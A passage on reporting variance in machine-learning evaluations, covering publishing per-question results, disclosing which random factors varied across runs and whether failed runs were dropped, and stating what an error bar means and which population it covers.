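The table of results for ten runs on 10,000 examples has 100,000 right-or-wrong entries, which take up only about 13 kilobytes. Wang could measure the noise of SWE-bench Verified because its leaderboard publishes results for each question. Wang asks other benchmark builders to do the same. Public results also allow analyses that the original team did not plan, such as Knopov and Shvai's comparison of variances from the MultiBERTs' answers.

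To interpret the number of runs, readers need to know which random choices varied and which stayed fixed, including whether the runs share a pretrained model or a single hyperparameter search. They also need to know how the researchers chose each run's final checkpoint and whether they left out any failed runs. Dropping one bad run out of three would have reduced the Greek spread from 4.4 points to about 0.1.

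Each error bar needs a definition and a population. In "85.3 ± 0.6 over five runs", the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 points if the 0.6 is itself a standard deviation, 1.3 points if it is a standard error, and 0.5 points if it is half the width of a 95% interval. The 0.6 could also describe uncertainty over new runs on the same test set, new examples from the same hospital, or both. A caption can state the definition and the population together, as in "95% interval for the difference between recipes, for new runs and new slides from this hospital, from resampling ten runs per recipe and ten slides".
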